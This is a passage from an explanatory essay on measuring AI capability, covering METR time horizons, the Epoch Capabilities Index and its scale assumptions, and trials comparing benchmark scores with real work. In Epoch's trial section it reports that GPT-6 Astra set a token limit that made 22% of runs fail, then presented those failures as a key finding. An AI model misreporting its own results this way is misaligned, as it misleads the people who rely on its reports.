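METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

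In one of the judgement tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, so its bar was presumably lower than being useful in practice. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

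One likely reason for the gap is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works well when a program can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take years to confirm. METR's original tasks all have automatic checks, so they resemble the work where this training is most effective.

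Judgement tasks are also harder to turn into a time horizon. Someone could time experts as they design an evaluation, but whether the design passes depends on how demanding the reviewers are. A model might pass half the time and have a horizon of days if reviewers accept anything workable, but the same designs might all fail if reviewers accept only what they would use themselves. This is much less of a problem for software that has to pass a fixed set of tests.

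The results so far give reason not to extend the software trend to research as a whole, but they cover few kinds of judgement. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

### How close task length comes to general power

Long tasks usually require an agent to plan, keep track of what it has tried and recover from its mistakes, so an increase in the length of the tasks it can finish is better evidence of power to reach goals than a rising score on exam questions.

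But human time measures only one kind of difficulty. Multiplying two hundred-digit numbers by hand takes a person hours, but a computer can do it almost instantly. Knowing when to stop pressing a nervous client may take an experienced negotiator only a few seconds. METR calls human time a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for a model. METR's tasks also have clearly stated goals, come with the tools and seldom require dealing with other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people graded their work as a whole.

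Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that measured time horizons are far longer than the tasks AI can complete in ordinary work. He compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch Capabilities Index scores with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from internal use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR didn't measure those horizons directly. Even a much smaller gap would matter to anyone who reads a horizon as the length of job they can hand over to an AI.

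METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A critic replying to readers of Transformer isn't persuaded that these trends support one another. The critic argues that the same errors could appear in every field, because many of the human completion times in the other fields are guesses, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models for all of them.

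Very long tasks raise a separate problem because large projects usually break into pieces. Cotra points out that a team can easily divide up a month-long project, but not the work of fixing one small bug. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could manage a project of any size by giving the pieces to copies of itself. Its measured horizon might then jump from weeks to years without much change in the underlying model.

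Cotra thinks splitting a long project into short tasks probably won't work completely. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might be a two-month task. But agents are cheap and patient, and could keep far more thorough records than a human team would. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would take, which would discount work that people can do in parallel.

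### What a broader suite would have to show

A single horizon could still describe a general power if models' strengths in different fields rose together. Suppose each field $f$ has a fixed adjustment $c_f$ that is the same for every model:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h+c_f-\log_2 t)}}.$$

Software has an adjustment of zero. If planning laboratory experiments has an adjustment of −3, every model's horizon for that work is an eighth of its software horizon. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software would then have a two-hour horizon in planning experiments. This formula roughly predicts METR's finding that horizons in different domains follow similar trends at different levels.

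Researchers could test it by estimating the adjustments from older models and using them to predict how newer models will do in each field. The fields should include some that AI companies have had little reason to train for, such as investigating a fraud or organising the repair of a flooded building. Each field would need short and long tasks, with completion times from several people who started with the same information. Where no program can check the result, experts could agree on a standard for passing, then grade human and AI work without knowing which was which.

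If the predictions held, one horizon and a list of adjustments would be enough to estimate how long a task a model could complete in each field. If instead two models with the same software horizon had very different horizons in fraud investigation, the software horizon would be one measure in a profile of abilities, alongside separate horizons for other kinds of work. Results from the suite would also have to show that longer tasks are harder for AI within each field, because a time horizon means little where a model is as likely to fail a ten-minute task as a ten-hour one.

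## Whether capability scores have meaningful units

A score can rank AI systems correctly even if equal differences in the score don't represent equal gains in capability. For example, METR's time horizon is measured in hours, but each extra hour may not represent the same gain. People who say that AI progress is speeding up, or that one release was a bigger advance than another, need a score on which equal differences do represent equal gains.

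### Order, interval and ratio scales

Someone who tests baths by hand can put them in order from coldest to hottest, but can't say how much hotter one is than the next. Their order forms an ordinal scale. A Celsius thermometer provides an interval scale, on which equal differences in number mean equal differences in temperature. A rise from 100°C to 120°C is twice as large as a rise from 20°C to 30°C. The same is true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

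Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. The Celsius scale sets zero at the freezing point of water, so 40°C isn't twice as hot as 20°C. On the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero, the two temperatures are about 313 and 293, so the hotter one is only about 7% higher.

Benchmark scores are a ratio scale for the number of correct answers. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right has 50% more correct answers than one who gets four, but few people would conclude that the first pupil is 50% better at mathematics. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes the two inferences this conclusion would require, from the score to whatever the test measures, and from that to what people care about. The order of scores can be preserved through both steps even if the connections are loose, but equal intervals are preserved only if both connections are almost exact.

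### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks are too easy or too hard for most models, so a single test can rarely compare models released years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big).$$

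$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped logistic curve as in the Rasch model, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Unlike the Rasch model, the formula allows slopes to differ between benchmarks, and it treats a whole benchmark as one item.

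Suppose model A scores 88% and model B scores 27% on a benchmark with a slope of one. Running the curve backwards gives each model's distance from the benchmark's difficulty:

$$\ln\frac{0.88}{0.12}\approx 2,\qquad \ln\frac{0.27}{0.73}\approx -1.$$

A is two units above the difficulty and B is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. If the slope were two, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

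The formula can also compare models that never took the same test. If A scores 27% on a harder benchmark, again with a slope of one, that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above A's capability. A newer model that scores 50% on it is then one unit above A and four units above B, even though B never took the harder test.

In practice, nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand. Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities, choosing the values that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which would have given little basis for comparing those models with the rest.

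The formula fits equally well if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if they all double and the slopes halve. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them using WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On the resulting scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI's published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### Epoch's case for the index

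Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad ability useful across many tasks. A value means nothing by itself, but Epoch considers the scale linear. In theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. Epoch doesn't claim that other quantities rise linearly with the index. When it launched the ECI, for example, each gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

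Several results support the index. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues also compared the estimated capabilities with the logarithm of the time horizon and found an $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. The capability of the leading models rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though the calculation used no release dates.

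Users can also interpret an ECI value by looking at the benchmark scores of a model that has it. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142 scored 78% on practice problems for a mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Before that, it rose by 6 points a year. GPT-4 scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November (*The Epoch Brief*, 11 November 2026).

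Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. Epoch puts the subject scores on the same scale as its general index, so Astra's 170 in mathematics means that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 170.

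Epoch recalculates the whole scale as results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Epoch's score for Astra had risen from 166 to 169 by November. Small differences between models also fall within the margin of error. In the September data, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 154.6, and their 90% intervals overlap almost completely.

### How the assumed curve sets the intervals

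Lewis argues that AI capability has "no good y-axis", meaning no scale on which each unit represents the same improvement. He begins with IQ tests, whose designers traditionally rank people by their number of right answers, then fit the ranking to a bell curve with an average of 100. The choice of curve makes the gap from 85 to 100 equal to the gap from 130 to 145, and the test results provide no evidence that the two gaps represent equal gains in intelligence.

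The logistic curve likewise determines how much each improvement counts in the ECI. On a benchmark with a slope of one, an improvement from 88% to 98% counts as 1.9 units, almost twice as much as an improvement from 27% to 50%. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability, the first improvement would count for less than half as much as the second.

Benchmark results can't easily show which curve is right, because they are too noisy near 0% and 100%, where the curves differ most. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues tried both, cutting off the straight line at 0% and 100%, the two fitted about equally well ($R^2$ of 0.864 and 0.868). Chess had better data, and its rating system switched from a bell-shaped curve to the logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the old curve predicted.

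Lewis considers this a fairly minor fault, since most reasonable curves give the same broad picture. Even replacing each model's ECI with its rank hardly changes the shape of the graph (correlation about 0.97). He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, and anyone could stretch or squeeze parts of the scale without making the fit worse.

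A stricter model would provide better units. If all benchmarks had the same slope, the formula would reduce to the Rasch model, and one extra unit of ability would multiply the odds of success by about 2.7 on every item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, explains that evaluators can test the conditions for such a scale on AI systems because they can observe how often a system succeeds. One condition is that if one system does better than another on one question, it must do better on all of them. Specialised models could easily violate this condition.

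Lewis objects that even a perfect Rasch scale, though its units would be right, would measure the wrong quantity. It would measure the odds of answering the test's questions correctly, and nobody knows how those odds relate to ability at mathematics or programming in general. He makes a similar point about Elo ratings, which chess players use and which rest on the same mathematics. In chess, skill is more or less the chance of winning, so the odds are what people want to know. But if one model beats another at programming contests 99.9% of the time, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, and it would be strange to call it a thousand times better at programming.

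### Whether new benchmarks bent the trend

If a company released a hundred small updates instead of one large one, it would seem to have made a hundred steps forward on a graph of ranks. Lewis thinks the choice of benchmarks can distort the ECI similarly, because researchers write new tests to distinguish between current models. If progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, scores could still jump with every release. The slopes in the formula are supposed to correct for this, but the correction depends on the shared curve.

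He suspects that 2024 is such a case. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed from April of that year, rising from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year. (Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.) The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, but many new benchmarks also appeared that year in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where those models do best.

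When progress in one skill really does accelerate, the apparent effect on general capability depends on how much weight an index gives that skill. Suppose models gain 2 points a year in both reasoning and general knowledge, until a new training method raises the gain in reasoning to 6. The yearly gain in an index combining the two would rise from 2 points to 2.4 if reasoning had a tenth of the weight, and to 5.6 if it had nine tenths.

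Lewis offers some evidence for this explanation. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the slopes could differ for another reason. Most of the models in the data are recent, and many old benchmarks are saturated for them.

METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to four. Lewis suspects the same distortion here, so this may not be independent confirmation. About a quarter of METR's tasks are single actions that take seconds, and most of the rest are jobs with many steps. Because errors compound over many steps, a small gain in reliability raises success on long jobs much more than on single actions. Steady progress could therefore have seemed to speed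 up around 2024, when models moved from single actions to longer jobs.

This explanation is incomplete, because METR sets each task's difficulty by how long people take, so steeper results on long tasks wouldn't by themselves change the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI would also have to vary along the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, which suggests that it does vary. The leading models crossed roughly that range between late 2023 and early 2025, so their horizons could have grown unusually fast without any speedup in underlying progress.

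Researchers could test whether progress sped up in every subject or only in reasoning by running models from 2023 to 2026 on one fixed set of tasks, with several levels of difficulty in both reasoning and other subjects. If it sped up only in reasoning, the size of the acceleration in any overall index would depend on how much weight reasoning had.

### If capability were proportional to the time horizon

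Unlike the ECI, the time horizon has a natural unit and a true zero. Lewis tests whether it could serve as a scale of capability by assuming that capability is proportional to it. By his figures, the 50% horizon rose by 426 minutes, from 293 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. On that assumption, a single update to one model would be a greater advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5.

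METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, and Lewis acknowledges that the model was somewhat above the trend. On the 80% horizon, the step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the latest step in any quantity that keeps doubling will be large compared with all earlier progress. If horizons double every six months, the gain over the past six months always equals all the gain before it.

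The oddity disappears if we count doublings instead of minutes. The table compares the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 with the step from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The horizons are Lewis's for the Claude models and METR's January 2026 estimate of 3.6 minutes for GPT-4. The ECI values are Epoch's from September.

| Scale | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Second step as a share of the first |
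|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in minutes | 289 | 426 | 147% |
| Doublings of the time horizon | 6.3 | 1.3 | 20% |
| ECI points | 24.0 | 5.0 | 21% |

The last two rows agree closely, which fits Lewis's remark that the ECI and time horizon graphs are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. The same models seem to improve steadily on one graph and explosively on the other.

Lewis gives a reason to prefer doublings. Studies of people suggest that the time a person takes on a task grows exponentially with how hard it is for them. METR found that its engineers were about ten times as fast as outside experts on tasks from METR's code, but few people would call those engineers ten times as capable. On this account, horizons grow exponentially because of how human working time relates to difficulty, and AI ability itself may be rising steadily.

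Employers pay for labour by the hour, so someone interested in economic output could argue that a system able to do jobs twice as long is worth twice as much. Lewis accepts that the measurements are consistent with both this reading and the opposite one, but he objects to treating them as if they settled the choice.

### Whether successful predictions can justify a scale

Defenders of capability scores can point out that thermometers also began without a theory. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so early thermometers gave slightly different scales. Scientists improved their instruments and the theory of heat together, using each to refine the other. AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists in trying to do the same, since a model doesn't get tired and they can reset it after every test.

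Early thermometers nearly agreed with one another, but one measure of AI progress can rise in a straight line while another rises exponentially. AI also lacks fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water, which anyone could use to check a new thermometer.

A scale can also be justified by its predictions. This partly justifies the ECI, which predicts benchmark scores and time horizons better than most single tests do. Epoch AI also hopes to find that an extra point at the frontier corresponds to a certain amount of revenue. That would give the points a practical meaning even if nobody could say what general capability is.

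Accurate predictions don't by themselves determine the units, however. If each ECI point multiplies the time horizon by a constant, someone could replace the ECI with its exponential and predict horizons just as accurately with a different formula. But if revenue, research output and time horizons all followed simple rules on the ECI scale and complicated ones on every other scale, researchers would have a good reason to adopt its units, much as physicists choose a temperature scale that keeps the laws of heat simple.

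The ECI also has no pass mark. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Giving up on a single quantity

Perhaps no one will find a better scale, because there is no single quantity to measure. On this deflationary view, "AI capability" is a loose name for many different measurements, and it is a mistake to ask which one gives the true amount. People already accept this in other fields, and Lewis gives the example of football. Coaches can time a player's sprints and measure his height, but a winger needs speed more than a goalkeeper does, and clubs decide whom to sign without anyone looking for a unit of footballing ability.

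The view is useful in practice because people can replace an argument about general capability with narrower questions they can answer with evidence. Someone who wants to know whether AI is a serious threat to computer security can look at recorded attacks, insurance premiums and tests of hacking skill. Lewis thinks economic figures are the least bad general summary. The amount buyers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is.

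Lewis doesn't fully accept the deflationary view that capability is only whatever a chosen test measures. If that were true, no definition could be wrong, yet measuring a happy childhood by the price of the birthday presents would clearly be a mistake. People can also compare some gaps without an agreed unit. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. So the everyday idea of capability may contain more than a ranking, though much less than a scale with equal units.

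### Questions that need only an order

Many practical questions about AI need no units of capability at all.

| Question | What the answer requires |
|---|---|
| Which of two models is better at a given kind of work? | An order |
| Has a model passed the level at which a safety rule applies? | An order and a fixed threshold |
| How many months is one company behind another? | An order and release dates |
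| Was GPT-5 a bigger advance than GPT-4? | A way to compare gaps |
| Is progress speeding up? | Equal intervals |
| Is one model twice as capable as another? | Equal intervals and a true zero |

Even the order of two models can depend on the subject, as with Astra and Fable 5.1, so a buyer who wants a model for programming should use the software ranking. The comparison in months works because its unit is time. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had an ECI of 157.3 when it came out in July 2026. The first model with a higher score was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released in March, so Kimi K3 was about four months behind. Stretching parts of the ECI scale wouldn't change that gap, because the models would stay in the same order. Errors in the scores could change it, since the 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7.

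Computing power can serve as a unit in the same way. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that reached about the same capability as earlier ones with less training computation. The computation required fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, depending on the capability level, with a median of about 10. The estimate is very rough, but a tenfold reduction in computation has a clear meaning, unlike a tenfold gain in capability.

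It is harder to tell whether progress is speeding up. An observer could list milestones, such as repairing a small program and then building a large one, and check whether the time between them is shrinking. But the answer could depend on how far apart in difficulty the observer chose to place the milestones.

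## Whether test scores predict results in real work

An employer choosing between two AI systems needs to know which will do the employer's work better and whether the results will be good enough to use. It doesn't need a unit of capability for this. A test could identify the better system every time without showing whether either one is good enough.

### Epoch's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has given models work that its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

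Epoch graded the results against a rubric listing the requirements its employees' work has to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

Two systems that both average 65% can differ greatly in how useful they are to an employer. One that meets every requirement on six tasks out of ten, and an eighth of the requirements on the other four, could take over six tasks, while one that meets 65% of the requirements on each of the ten could take over none. The leading models Epoch tested were closer to the second case, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if an employee had submitted it.

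The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow, but its chart was cluttered, while an Epoch designer's was simple.

None of the six models in Hong's November trial met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about eight points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Fable 5.1 had in October. Also in November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards".

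The index could still be a good guide to which model comes closest to the standard. In October, the two leading models had index scores of 166 and 169, so a rough tie on Epoch's tasks was about what the index would predict. But the scores didn't indicate that both models would fall short of the standard.

Epoch's way of choosing tasks also makes complete failure more likely. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models can do, models will always look unable to do the job when judged on the remaining tasks. A fairer record of progress would also count the removed tasks.

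### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a more direct comparison because automatic tests and people can grade the same code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The researchers picked one run per task at random and compared its automatic test results with their own judgement of whether the project could merge the code into its main version without substantial extra work. They looked for five kinds of fault, including incorrect core functions and inadequate testing.

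The agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't ready to use. Some of it lacked proper tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written. An automatic test of what a program does would miss most of these faults, though they make the program harder for other people to maintain.

Eighteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, so METR (2026) ran a larger comparison. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects from SWE-bench Verified. On average, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the automatic grader's. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, because of poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program or failures in core functionality.

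Maintainers sometimes reject good human work, so METR also had them review human-written changes as a baseline. If they accepted 80% of the human changes and 40% of the AI ones, for example, the adjusted acceptance rate for AI would be 40% divided by 80%, or 50%. After this kind of adjustment, the agents did about half as well as their benchmark scores suggested.

METR doesn't conclude that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. If maintainers accepted half as much of every model's work as the automatic grader did, the models would stay in the same order, and a buyer could halve the scores to correct them. Halving every score wouldn't work if some models wrote much cleaner code than others. METR also found weaker evidence that models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the benchmark's.

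The comparison was harder for the agents than ordinary work would be, because they had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after feedback. METR thinks better prompts and set-up could fix many of the remaining quality problems.

### Whether developers work faster

A system whose work needs correcting could still save time overall. METR tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects. Each developer completed about 16 real issues from their normal work, METR's Becker said at an AI Engineer conference. METR randomly decided, for each issue, whether the developer could use AI. This design compares each developer's work with and without AI on similar issues, so differences in skill between developers matter much less.

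The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They still estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, as the programmer Simon Willison reported.

The tools were from early 2025, and better ones followed. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that developers who had returned for a second study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

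METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose AI would halve the time a developer needs for five of her ten two-hour tasks and make no difference to the rest. AI would reduce her total from 20 hours to 15. If she keeps the five faster tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI, the study will find no saving.

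Many developers had also begun running several agents at once. If three agents each take an hour on a task that would take the developer an hour by hand, each task still takes an hour, but she finishes three in that time instead of one. METR now considers this type of trial unreliable and is changing its methods.

Surveys avoid some of these problems but depend on people's impressions. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that participants' median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. METR expected speed to rise more than value. One possible reason is that people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before.

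The participants also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value in March 2025, around the time developers in METR's trial were slower with AI. The two groups did different work, and value isn't the same as speed, so the results don't strictly conflict. But METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the trial had been about their own speed.

### From more code to more software

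Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed work through to the finished product. They combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with data on when those developers used AI. They compared changes in output after developers adopted a tool with changes among similar developers. Commits (saved sets of changes to code) rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative increase was 140% when developers added interactive agents and 180% when they added autonomous ones.

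The increase was much smaller at later stages. A summary by MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, gives increases of 50% in projects and 30% in releases, the versions published for users. In four major app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to steps that still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions. A standard formula shows what such a low value implies. If $A$ is the amount of coding, $H$ the amount of human work such as reviewing and deciding what to build, and both start at 1 with equal weight, output is

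$$Y=\left(\tfrac12A^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since $(0.25-1)/0.25=-3$. If coding rises by 180%, so that $A=2.8$, and human work stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by at most 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the result is close to the 30% increase in releases.

The amount of software in a release can vary, however. Commits per release roughly doubled (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2), so each release may have contained more improvements, though commits may also have become smaller. App usage didn't grow, which suggests that users didn't gain much, but people have limited time for apps however good they become.

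Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, is more optimistic about Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa applied several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that code is no wordier than it was before 2025 and that each line is as useful, and others at METR disagree with it. Counting completed experiments, or results that changed the company's next model, would be a better test than counting lines of code.

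### Three explanations for the gap

Suppose a model gets excellent scores for drafting contracts, but a law firm that adopts it completes hardly any more contracts than before. The test may not have measured a skill the work requires, such as noticing that a client has asked for the wrong kind of contract. The drafts may be fine but wait a week for the one partner who can approve them. Or the lawyers may still be working as they did before, asking the model for single paragraphs when it could draft the whole document.

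Each explanation predicts that a different change would close the gap:

| Explanation | What should close the gap | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The test missed a needed skill | A model that has the skill | Staff and procedures |
| The work has another bottleneck | More partners to approve drafts | Model and methods |
| People have not yet adapted | Training, practice and new ways of working | Model and number of staff |

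Epoch's trial is good evidence of missing skills, because the models worked alone and didn't have to wait for anyone. Astra made a mistake in judgement when it misread its own failed runs, and METR also found models weak at designing useful evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is a commentator's impression, supported by mostly negative user feedback, but it concerns a skill that a test with clear instructions wouldn't measure.

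The fall from commits to releases fits a bottleneck better, since the developers did produce more code. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that many limits on AI's effects lie outside the systems. However, poor code could produce the same pattern. If half of an agent's changes need repair, human review slows because the agent lacks a skill, and hiring more reviewers would hide that weakness without fixing it.

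Evidence about adaptation is the weakest. In METR's later study, the returning developers seemed to save more time than the new recruits, which might reflect practice, but the intervals for the two groups overlap widely. Researchers could test this by giving some teams training and time to reorganise their work, and giving other teams the same model without either.

### Benchmarks built from paid work

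Some researchers have tried to reduce the gap by making tests more like jobs. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three such benchmarks: the Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety and Scale AI), GDPval (OpenAI), and APEX-Agents (Mercor).

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Source | Real freelance projects | Tasks written by experts | Tasks written by experts |
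| Kind of work | Multimedia, such as video and product design | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grader | Human experts | Human experts | A language model with a rubric |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already completed through the website Upwork, for an average fee of about $600. In one project, the freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The AI system gets the client's brief and any files it needs. Experts then judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

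For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, chose 44 occupations done largely on computers, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote that meets international standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score in February, winning 60% of comparisons and tying 14%.

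Task length alone probably does not explain the large difference between the two scores. If the failure rate were constant, 74% success on seven-hour tasks would imply about 29% on 29-hour tasks, far above the observed 4%. The freelance projects also require sound, images and specialised software, which models handle less well than text. The low score is therefore useful to an employer who needs animations, but it may understate what models can do for one who needs reports.

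Progress has also differed between benchmarks. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the top score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% at its launch in late 2025 and below 5% in mid-2026. By contrast, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a score of 75.5% on APEX-Agents for Claude Sonnet 5.5 by September 2026. Mercor had revised the test since February, so the increase from 30% isn't all progress. Even so, the difference suggests that no single benchmark can represent "economic work".

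All three benchmarks leave out much of what makes a job difficult. The system receives one set of instructions and hands in one result, while a human worker can ask the client questions and respond to comments. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval supply only the information needed for the task. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects, but no company strategy or office politics. Brand and Burnham expect systems with higher scores to be more useful, mainly for separate tasks that people delegate while they spend more time planning and checking. They don't think high scores would show that AI could do a whole job.

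This also limits what the statistical evidence can show. Zhu predicted scores on practical tests that only imitate work, and those scores are easier to predict than whether a client pays the bill and comes back.

### When weak elicitation lowers the score

Some of the low scores on the Remote Labor Index may reflect weak elicitation. Its first runs gave models one hour for projects that had taken people an average of 29 hours, and the computers lacked much of the relevant software. One set-up used Linux, which can't run Photoshop, so models had to use a less capable program. Another encouraged models to make videos with a particular Google model, and any text the Google model rendered badly counted against the models being tested.

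The developers later extended the time limit and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. Weak elicitation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the low scores, although the tools were still a poor fit for some projects.

Brand and Burnham suspect a similar problem in APEX-Agents, where models had to manage 79 special tools, many of which duplicated ordinary programming tools the models already knew. But a different scaffold doesn't always help. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticised METR for not using the coding products Claude Code and Codex in its time-horizon tests, but was then corrected to say that METR had tried both and found no difference.

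A tester can check for weak elicitation by giving a specialist a fixed budget to improve the prompts and tools on practice tasks, then testing the model on new ones. If the score rises sharply, the original result mostly reflected the set-up. Users won't all make the same effort, so predictions about ordinary use should also be based on tests with an ordinary set-up. The score after specialist work better predicts what a determined user could achieve.

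### When a system recognises the test

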